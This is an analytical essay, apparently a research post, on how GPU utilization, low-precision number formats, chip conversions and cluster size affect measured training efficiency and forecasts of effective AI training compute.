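Ordinary mistakes can lower utilization more than a change of chip does. When a robotics model on 256 H100s had a low OFU, the developers found that a debugging option had been left on, which made the GPUs wait for slow checks between CPUs at every exchange of data. Turning it off raised OFU 2.5-fold.

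Elon Musk's company xAI had an even lower MFU of around 11%, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. The company had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but said most competitors struggle to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares it with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google. Those numbers match the best stage of Llama 3.1 405B and Google's 2022 run for PaLM, so the article compares a company-wide figure with two single runs.

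The Information attributes the low utilization partly to researchers using GPUs in bursts, then leaving them idle while they study the results. Idle time between runs lowers a fleet's average utilization but not the MFU of any run. If the 11% includes idle GPUs, it is fairer to compare it with Beam's 13% over its whole pretraining, which is not much higher.

It is also unclear how much newer chips contributed. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by the bank Mirae Asset Securities that Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres, held about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, which would make about nine in ten of them Hopper GPUs. When one job spans several types of GPU, the faster ones wait for the slower ones. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) also reports communication delays between Colossus 1 and xAI's other sites. But Colossus 1 held less than half of the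 500,000 GPUs, and the memo's figure has no breakdown by chip.

### NVIDIA's run on 6,144 GB200s

Pedersen and colleagues also analysed 174 jobs, totalling 711 hours (about 30 days), from one very large pretraining run that used as many GPUs as Beam. The MoE model combined attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The run normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but its developers switched to BF16 alone several times while they investigated problems.

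Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant after these switches, while MFU rose. The team had calculated MFU against the mixed-precision peak, which falls when all the arithmetic moves to BF16. Suppose half the arithmetic had been in NVFP4 and half in BF16. The mixed-precision peak would have been 4,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 2,500 in BF16 alone. A constant 800 TFLOP/s would have been 20% of the peak before the switch and 32% after it.

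OFU, which comes from hardware counters and doesn't depend on the number format, rose along with MFU, and the two measures agreed to within one percentage point on average. The rise in MFU therefore didn't come only from the change of denominator. The tensor cores were busy for more of each step in BF16, as expected when the same multiplications take longer, but the whole step took about as long as before.

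Low precision therefore made this run almost no faster. In terms of Amdahl's law, its low-precision share was close to zero after subtracting the overhead. Anyone judging by MFU alone would have concluded that BF16 made training more efficient, but training speed did not change.

Pedersen and colleagues do not explain why the faster multiplications did not shorten the step. Converting numbers to FP4 and FP8 may have taken as much time as the multiplications saved. Communication or kernel launches may instead have limited the step's speed, leaving the faster tensor cores idle for longer. The developers may also have changed other settings during debugging. Timing each part of the step in each mode would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only utilization relative to the run's average, not absolute throughput. The phrase "roughly constant" could also cover a difference of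 a few percent.

The model may have been Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA also trained in NVFP4 and which has the same combination of experts, attention and Mamba layers. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept the last 16 of 108 layers and some other parts in higher precision. It switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points to check accuracy, and tried BF16 again when training diverged, which did not help. If this was the same run, the higher-precision layers help explain the small gain, but they cannot fully explain it, because MFU would hardly have risen if almost all the arithmetic had already been in BF16.

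The result fits NVIDIA's benchmarks for the smaller Nemotron 3 Super, which gained only 2% on GB200s from switching from MXFP8 to NVFP4. It does not hold for large dense models, since Llama 3.1 405B gained 37% from the same change.

### The trend across published models

Epoch AI found that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 per year across 22 models for which it was known, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.2. At that rate, utilization would rise from 25% to 44% in six years, but the lower end of the interval corresponds to no growth. Epoch left utilization out of its breakdown of what drives the growth of training compute because it judged both the sample and the effect too small.

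Judging by its dates, the sample probably includes few models trained in FP8 and none trained on GB200 racks, though Epoch does not list the chips or formats used. The analysis covers frontier models since 2018, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already featured it in September 2025. A month earlier, Patel and Nishball had reported that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks. An earlier data set, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), stops at the end of 2023, before DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. The trend is therefore evidence that software kept up with hardware while developers trained in 16 bits, but it doesn't establish whether utilization fell once they adopted lower precision or Blackwell.

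With so few models, the choice of denominator also matters, because DeepSeek-V3, if included, could count as 39% or 19%. *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency* (Lowman, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the cloud company Lambda, avoids the problem by reporting only TFLOP/s for mixed-precision runs, since MFU has no commonly adopted definition for them.

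Changes in models and clusters are harder to correct for. Between 2023 and 2026, many developers moved from dense to MoE models around the time they adopted new chips and formats. Clusters also grew. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that in tests of ByteDance's training system, MFU for a dense 175-billion-parameter model fell from 59.1% to 55.2% as the number of GPUs rose to 12,288 on the same type of chip.

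Developers also choose what to publish. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. For more than 40% of them, they found no public indication of which chips the developers had used for training, let alone how efficiently. The published results tend to be good. Lowman and colleagues give 35–45% as the typical range for large runs, but base it on three published sources with figures between 38% and 47%.

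Even a detailed report can give peak throughput rather than typical throughput. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists throughput for MoE models on up to 512 B300s under the heading of production training. For each configuration, it reports the highest rate from any run, and for one run of only nine steps, it reports the best step. The software also assigned tokens to experts at random, which avoids the shifting imbalances of real training.

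Settings carried over from older chips can make a new chip look worse than it is. Lowman and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 70B on 16 B200s with the default settings in PyTorch's TorchTitan, which target the A100, and got an MFU of 24% in BF16. Those settings split every matrix across eight GPUs and recomputed all intermediate results to save memory. The B200 has enough memory to avoid the splitting and most of the recomputation. Dropping them, along with other changes, raised MFU to 50%, close to the 54% that NVIDIA's software reached on H100s with a similar model.

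## What it means for forecasts of effective compute

Forecasters often use the amount of computation that goes into training to predict how capable AI models will become. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation, so forecasters also multiply raw training compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. They call the product effective compute:

effective compute = chips × peak rate × utilization × training time × algorithmic efficiency.

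If real utilization is half the assumed figure, effective compute is half the forecast.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute, about 4.2-fold a year, into growth in peak rate per chip (1.41-fold), number of chips (1.69-fold) and training time (1.53-fold). Their product is only about 3.6 because the data for each factor cover different models. Epoch left out utilization, which amounts to treating it as constant. On a page updated in November 2026, Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

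Utilization matters less for estimates of existing models than for forecasts. Epoch AI prefers to calculate a model's training compute from its size and training data, which requires no utilization figure. When Epoch has to work from hardware, the usual utilization range of 30–50% fits easily within the threefold margin of error it allows for its most confident estimates. Forecasts of future training runs usually start from chips, so they require an assumption about utilization. If the error in that assumption grows every year, it changes the projected trend.

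### What forecasters assume

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project, includes a detailed *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. The chart of this growth assumes constant 40% utilization, but the table of the company's compute budget uses 30%. For training runs, Dean estimated 35% utilization in pretraining and 20% in post-training, the later stage that often uses reinforcement learning.

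The last two figures imply that average utilization falls even if the chips don't change. Dean expected post-training to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. Weighting the two figures by these shares gives an average of 29% in 2024 and 21% in late 2027.

Dean assumes 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or about 400 TFLOP/s. The DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth training runs reached 385 and 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, so the assumption was realistic for large runs at the time. The 30% figure covers all of the company's computing and may be too high, since training on several of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20%.

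In its 2024 report on whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI also assumed 40% utilization, but of the H100's FP8 peak. That is about 800 TFLOP/s per GPU, twice Dean's figure. NVIDIA's FP8 benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B came close to this rate, but DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth reached only half of it. Finishing a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs in six months takes 16 million H100s at 800 TFLOP/s each, and more than 32 million at 390 TFLOP/s.

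Epoch also assumed that FP8 would make training twice as energy-efficient as 16-bit formats. Patel and Nishball estimated that training GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s took 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8, which makes FP8 only 48% more efficient. With that figure, Epoch's estimate of the power needed for its projected training run would rise from 6 gigawatts to about 8.

Epoch left out losses from an imbalance between arithmetic and memory access because it was unclear how that balance would change. In a related calculation, it kept the smallest efficient batch per GPU fixed, but noted that this batch would grow if arithmetic outpaced bandwidth. With NVIDIA's specifications, Epoch's formula puts the batch at 295 tokens for an H100 in FP8, 312 for a GB200 and 456 for Rubin. Treating it as fixed therefore worked well from the H100 to the GB200 but works less well for Rubin.

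### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Forecasters add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, usually by peak rate. This assumes that every chip has the same utilization as an H100. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* criticizes compute models for tracking theoretical peak performance instead of achieved performance.

The result also depends on the number format. In its 2024 report, Epoch counted H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit throughput. It calculated that an Amazon cluster with a peak of 65 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second would equal 66,000 H100s if that figure referred to 16-bit arithmetic, and 33,000 if it referred to 8-bit.

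Epoch AI's newer *AI Chip Sales* data define an H100-equivalent by peak dense 8-bit throughput, which Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100. By this measure, Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative global capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A GB200 equals 2.5 H100s at both 16 and 8 bits, but a Rubin GPU equals 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits. Before NVIDIA published detailed specifications, Dean had expected a Rubin GPU to equal 6 H100s at 16 bits.

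NVIDIA's benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B show how far such conversions can be from delivered throughput:

| GPU and format | Peak relative to H100 | Delivered throughput relative to H100 | Error when counting by peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GB200, FP8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −1% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 5.1 | 3.5 | +46% |
| GB300, FP8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | −21% |
| GB300, NVFP4 | 7.6 | 4.3 | +77% |

*The reference is an H100 in FP8, at 784 TFLOP/s delivered and 1,979 TFLOP/s peak.*

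A GB300's peak FP8 throughput is 2.5 times an H100's, but it delivered 3.2 times as much throughput in FP8. Its FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H100's FP8 peak, but it delivered only 4.3 times as much throughput in NVFP4. A forecast that converts GB300s to H100s by peak throughput can therefore be too low if it uses the GB300's FP8 peak and too high if it uses the FP4 peak.

Part of the newer chips' lead comes from the H100 having been tested on a larger cluster. If the H100 had run at the roughly 880 TFLOP/s implied by the MLPerf results, the GB300 would have delivered 2.8 times as much in FP8 and 3.8 times as much in NVFP4. Both GB300 errors would keep their sign, but the GB200's error in FP8 would change from −1% to +11%.

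Errors can be much larger for MoE models. Using FP4 peak instead of FP8 peak triples the number of H100s a GB300 counts as, but switching from MXFP8 to NVFP4 sped up Nemotron 3 Super by only 4%.

Total processing performance (TPP) reduces the problem by multiplying each peak rate by the number of bits in the format. Dean used it to define H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* uses it to compare prices. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8. A GB300 has a TPP of 40,000 in FP8 and 60,000 in FP4, so it counts as 2.5 H100s in FP8 or 3.8 in FP4. The FP4 ratio is only 12% below the 4.3 measured in NVFP4.

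The choice of number format also affects policy arguments. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure uses the FP8 peak for Blackwell chips, and the higher uses the FP4 peak. In the Llama benchmarks, NVFP4 delivered about 35% more than FP8. Even if all the US chips were Blackwell GPUs and gained that much, the advantage in training throughput would rise only from 21-fold to about 28-fold. FP4 may help more when serving models, but peak rates are a poor guide to performance there. Epoch AI published a separate index for inference in November 2026 that also compares chips by memory and communication.

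### The effect on growth rates

Suppose utilization falls steadily from 40% to 20% over three years. Each year it is then 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 times what it was the year before, so compute grows 4.2 × 0.79 ≈ 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. After three years, compute has grown 37-fold instead of 74-fold. If utilization then stays at 20%, every later compute milestone arrives about six months late, because compute growing 4.2-fold a year takes about six months to double.

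The same fall in utilization matters more when compute grows slowly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Dean's work, projects that growth in global AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

| Yearly growth at constant utilization | Yearly growth if utilization halves over three years | Delay once utilization stabilizes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 5 months |
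| 4.2 | 3.3 | 6 months |
| 2.2 | 1.7 | 11 months |
| 1.25 | 0.99 | 37 months |

*The first two rates describe the largest training runs and the last two describe global AI compute.*

At 1.25-fold growth, halving utilization over three years would stop delivered compute from growing at all.

Utilization for Llama 3.1 405B did fall almost that much, from 39.6% on the H100 in FP8 to 22.4% on the GB300 in NVFP4, and NVIDIA released the two chips about three years apart. But peak throughput in those formats rose 7.6-fold, so a forecaster who applied the lower utilization to an FP8 peak would underestimate effective compute.

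Delivered throughput per chip avoids this problem. Over those three years, it grew about 1.6-fold a year when the GB300 used NVFP4 and 1.5-fold when it used FP8. Peak throughput grew almost 2.0-fold a year with NVFP4 and 1.4-fold with FP8. Epoch's trend for peak throughput per chip, 1.41-fold a year, matches the FP8 figure. Extrapolating that trend at constant utilization would therefore have slightly underestimated the GB300's delivered throughput on this benchmark, even though utilization fell with NVFP4.

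### The quality cost of low precision

Epoch's database counts operations equally, whatever their precision. But a model trained at lower precision may learn less from the same data. If it needs *r* times as many tokens to match a model trained at higher precision, each FLOP is worth 1/*r* as much. Switching to the lower precision then raises effective compute only if the speedup is greater than *r*.

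*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares number formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. Compared with BF16, training loss, which measures prediction error, was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss, so each MXFP4 FLOP provided about 26% less effective compute than an NVFP4 FLOP.

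Accounting for extra tokens can reverse a ranking by speed. In Hu's tests, the fused MXFP4 software with a Hadamard transform processed 12% more tokens per second than the fastest NVFP4 version. If MXFP4 also needs 36% more tokens, its effective throughput is 1.12 / 1.36 ≈ 0.82 times that of NVFP4. The speed and token figures come from experiments on different models, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the speed advantage is much too small to make up for the extra tokens.

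NVIDIA did not measure how many extra tokens NVFP4 needs to match BF16. If 36% more tokens close a gap of one percentage point, then by rough extrapolation, closing a gap of 1.5 points takes about 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.6 times as many tokens. Hu's fastest NVFP4 version ran 1.77 times as fast as BF16, so its gain in effective compute would be only about 11%.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a small difference in loss does not always affect what a model can do. NVIDIA also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The loss gap stayed below 1% for most of training and rose to just over 1.5% at the end. Yet the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. It did somewhat better on multilingual tests and worse on coding, where it averaged 56.7% compared with 59.5%. NVIDIA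 suspects that noise explains the coding result.

Developers can also reduce the gap by switching to a more precise format near the end. NVIDIA found that using BF16 while the learning rate decays, which was the last 20% of training for the 12-billion-parameter model, brought the loss closer to the baseline. NVIDIA suggests that MXFP8 might work too. On GB200s, NVFP4 trained Llama 3.1 405B 37% faster than MXFP8. Processing the last 20% of tokens in MXFP8 would reduce that gain to about 28%.

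For MoE models that gain little speed from FP4, even a tiny loss of quality can cancel the speedup. Nemotron 3 Super ran 2–4% faster in NVFP4 than in MXFP8, so NVFP4 would be slower overall if it needed 5% more tokens to reach the same quality.

Forecasters need to subtract the quality lost by training in FP4 if they extrapolate algorithmic efficiency from models trained in 16 bits. If they measure efficiency by comparing models trained in FP4, the estimate already includes that loss, and subtracting it would count it twice.

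### How quickly new formats spread

A chip's peak FP4 throughput doesn't matter for training until developers train in FP4. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of models and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become standard around 2028, and 4-bit training may come later.

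Epoch could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models and could not classify many recent frontier models. Early adopters also tended to be large models, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. The leading labs may therefore adopt FP4 sooner than the average developer. Practice still varied in 2026, when NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 and Reflection trained Beam mostly in BF16 on GB300s.

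Slow adoption of FP4 spreads the fall in utilization over several years. If developers ran Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 half the time and NVFP4 the other half, a GB300 would deliver 3.7 times as much compute as an H100. A forecaster who counted every GB300 at its FP4 peak while all developers still used FP8 would overstate compute by a factor of 2.4.

### The limit from cluster size

Utilization can also fall because training runs get larger, even if the chips stay the same. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how large a run can get before data movement pushes MFU below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. In their simulation of three-month runs on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the limit was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for MoE models.

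A larger run with the same deadline needs more GPUs, so software has to divide each training step into smaller pieces. Bigger batches would give each GPU more to do, but beyond a certain size they barely improve each update of the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows only with the sixth root of training compute. Deeper models don't help much either, because layers have to run one after another. Eventually the matrices on each GPU become so small that the GPU spends more time moving data than multiplying.

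When bandwidth is the constraint, their formula for the largest efficient run simplifies to

limit ∝ (*B* × *t* × *G* × *M* × *W*² / (*L* × *P*²))².

Here *B* is the batch size, *L* the number of layers, *t* the training time and *G* the number of GPUs in an NVLink group. *P*, *M* and *W* are each GPU's peak rate, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth outside the group. Doubling the peak rate without improving anything else would reduce the limit 16-fold.

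Other changes in newer hardware have the opposite effect. From the H100 to the GB200, peak 16-bit throughput rose 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold, while NVLink groups grew from 8 GPUs to 72. If network bandwidth per GPU stayed the same, the limit would rise about 11-fold, to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. This estimate is optimistic because the formula treats communication inside a rack as free. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with NVLink connecting the whole cluster and found a limit of 4 × 10²⁹ FLOPs for dense models.

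Lower precision could raise or lower the limit, depending on how much of the data also shrinks. Real training lies between two extremes. The limit would rise fourfold if FP8 halved the size of everything that GPUs store and exchange, and it would fall 16-fold if all the data stayed at 16 bits.

The limit also depends on training time, and a run four times as long has a limit 16 times as high. On H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs for three months, 8 × 10²⁸ for six months and 3 × 10²⁹ for a year. Dean forecast a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs lasting from April 2026 to March 2027, which is well below the one-year limit. The run in Epoch's report would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs over six months, which is above the limit for H100s but below the limit of about 9 × 10²⁹ for GB200s. Cluster size is therefore unlikely to reduce utilization much in Dean's forecast, but could in Epoch's if the hardware resembled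 an H100 cluster.

All these limits are very uncertain because they depend on the square of the batch size. If useful batches grow with the cube root of training compute, as DeepSeek has reported, the H100 limit for a three-month run rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's complete model. Under the standard assumptions, adding GPUs stops helping at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs, because delays in communication and in starting each operation take up the whole three months. The model leaves out hardware failures, which would lower utilization further.

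### Low utilization can be economical

Developers care more about the cost and speed of training than about utilization. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and operate as an H100, including networking and power. It delivered 2.6 times as much computation on Llama 3.1 405B in FP8, so each unit of computation cost about 37% less.

| GPU and format | MFU | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOPs |
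|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, FP8 | 39.6% | $1.42 | $503,000 |
| GB200, FP8 | 40.1% | $2.27 | $315,000 |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 27.2% | $2.27 | $232,000 |

*Calculated from delivered throughput on Llama 3.1 405B, Patel and Nishball's H100 cost of $1.42 per hour without a rental margin, and their cost ratio of 1.6.*

NVFP4 on the GB200 has the lowest utilization of the options but is also the cheapest. To match the H100's cost per FLOP, a GB200 needs to deliver only 1,254 TFLOP/s, which is 25% of its FP8 peak or 12.5% of its FP4 peak. Utilization could therefore fall by more than two-thirds after a switch to NVFP4 before the H100 became cheaper per FLOP. NVFP4's cost advantage over FP8 on the GB200 is less secure, because it would disappear if NVFP4 needed about 36% more tokens to reach the same quality.

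With the 2.2-fold speedup from MLPerf, the GB200 would still cost about 27% less than the H100 for the same work. With the 2.6-fold speedup, it would lose its cost advantage if failures took up an additional 37% of its running time. Electricity may constrain some companies more than money does. A GB200 uses up to 1,200 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the GB200 delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per rated watt in FP8, and about twice as much in NVFP4.
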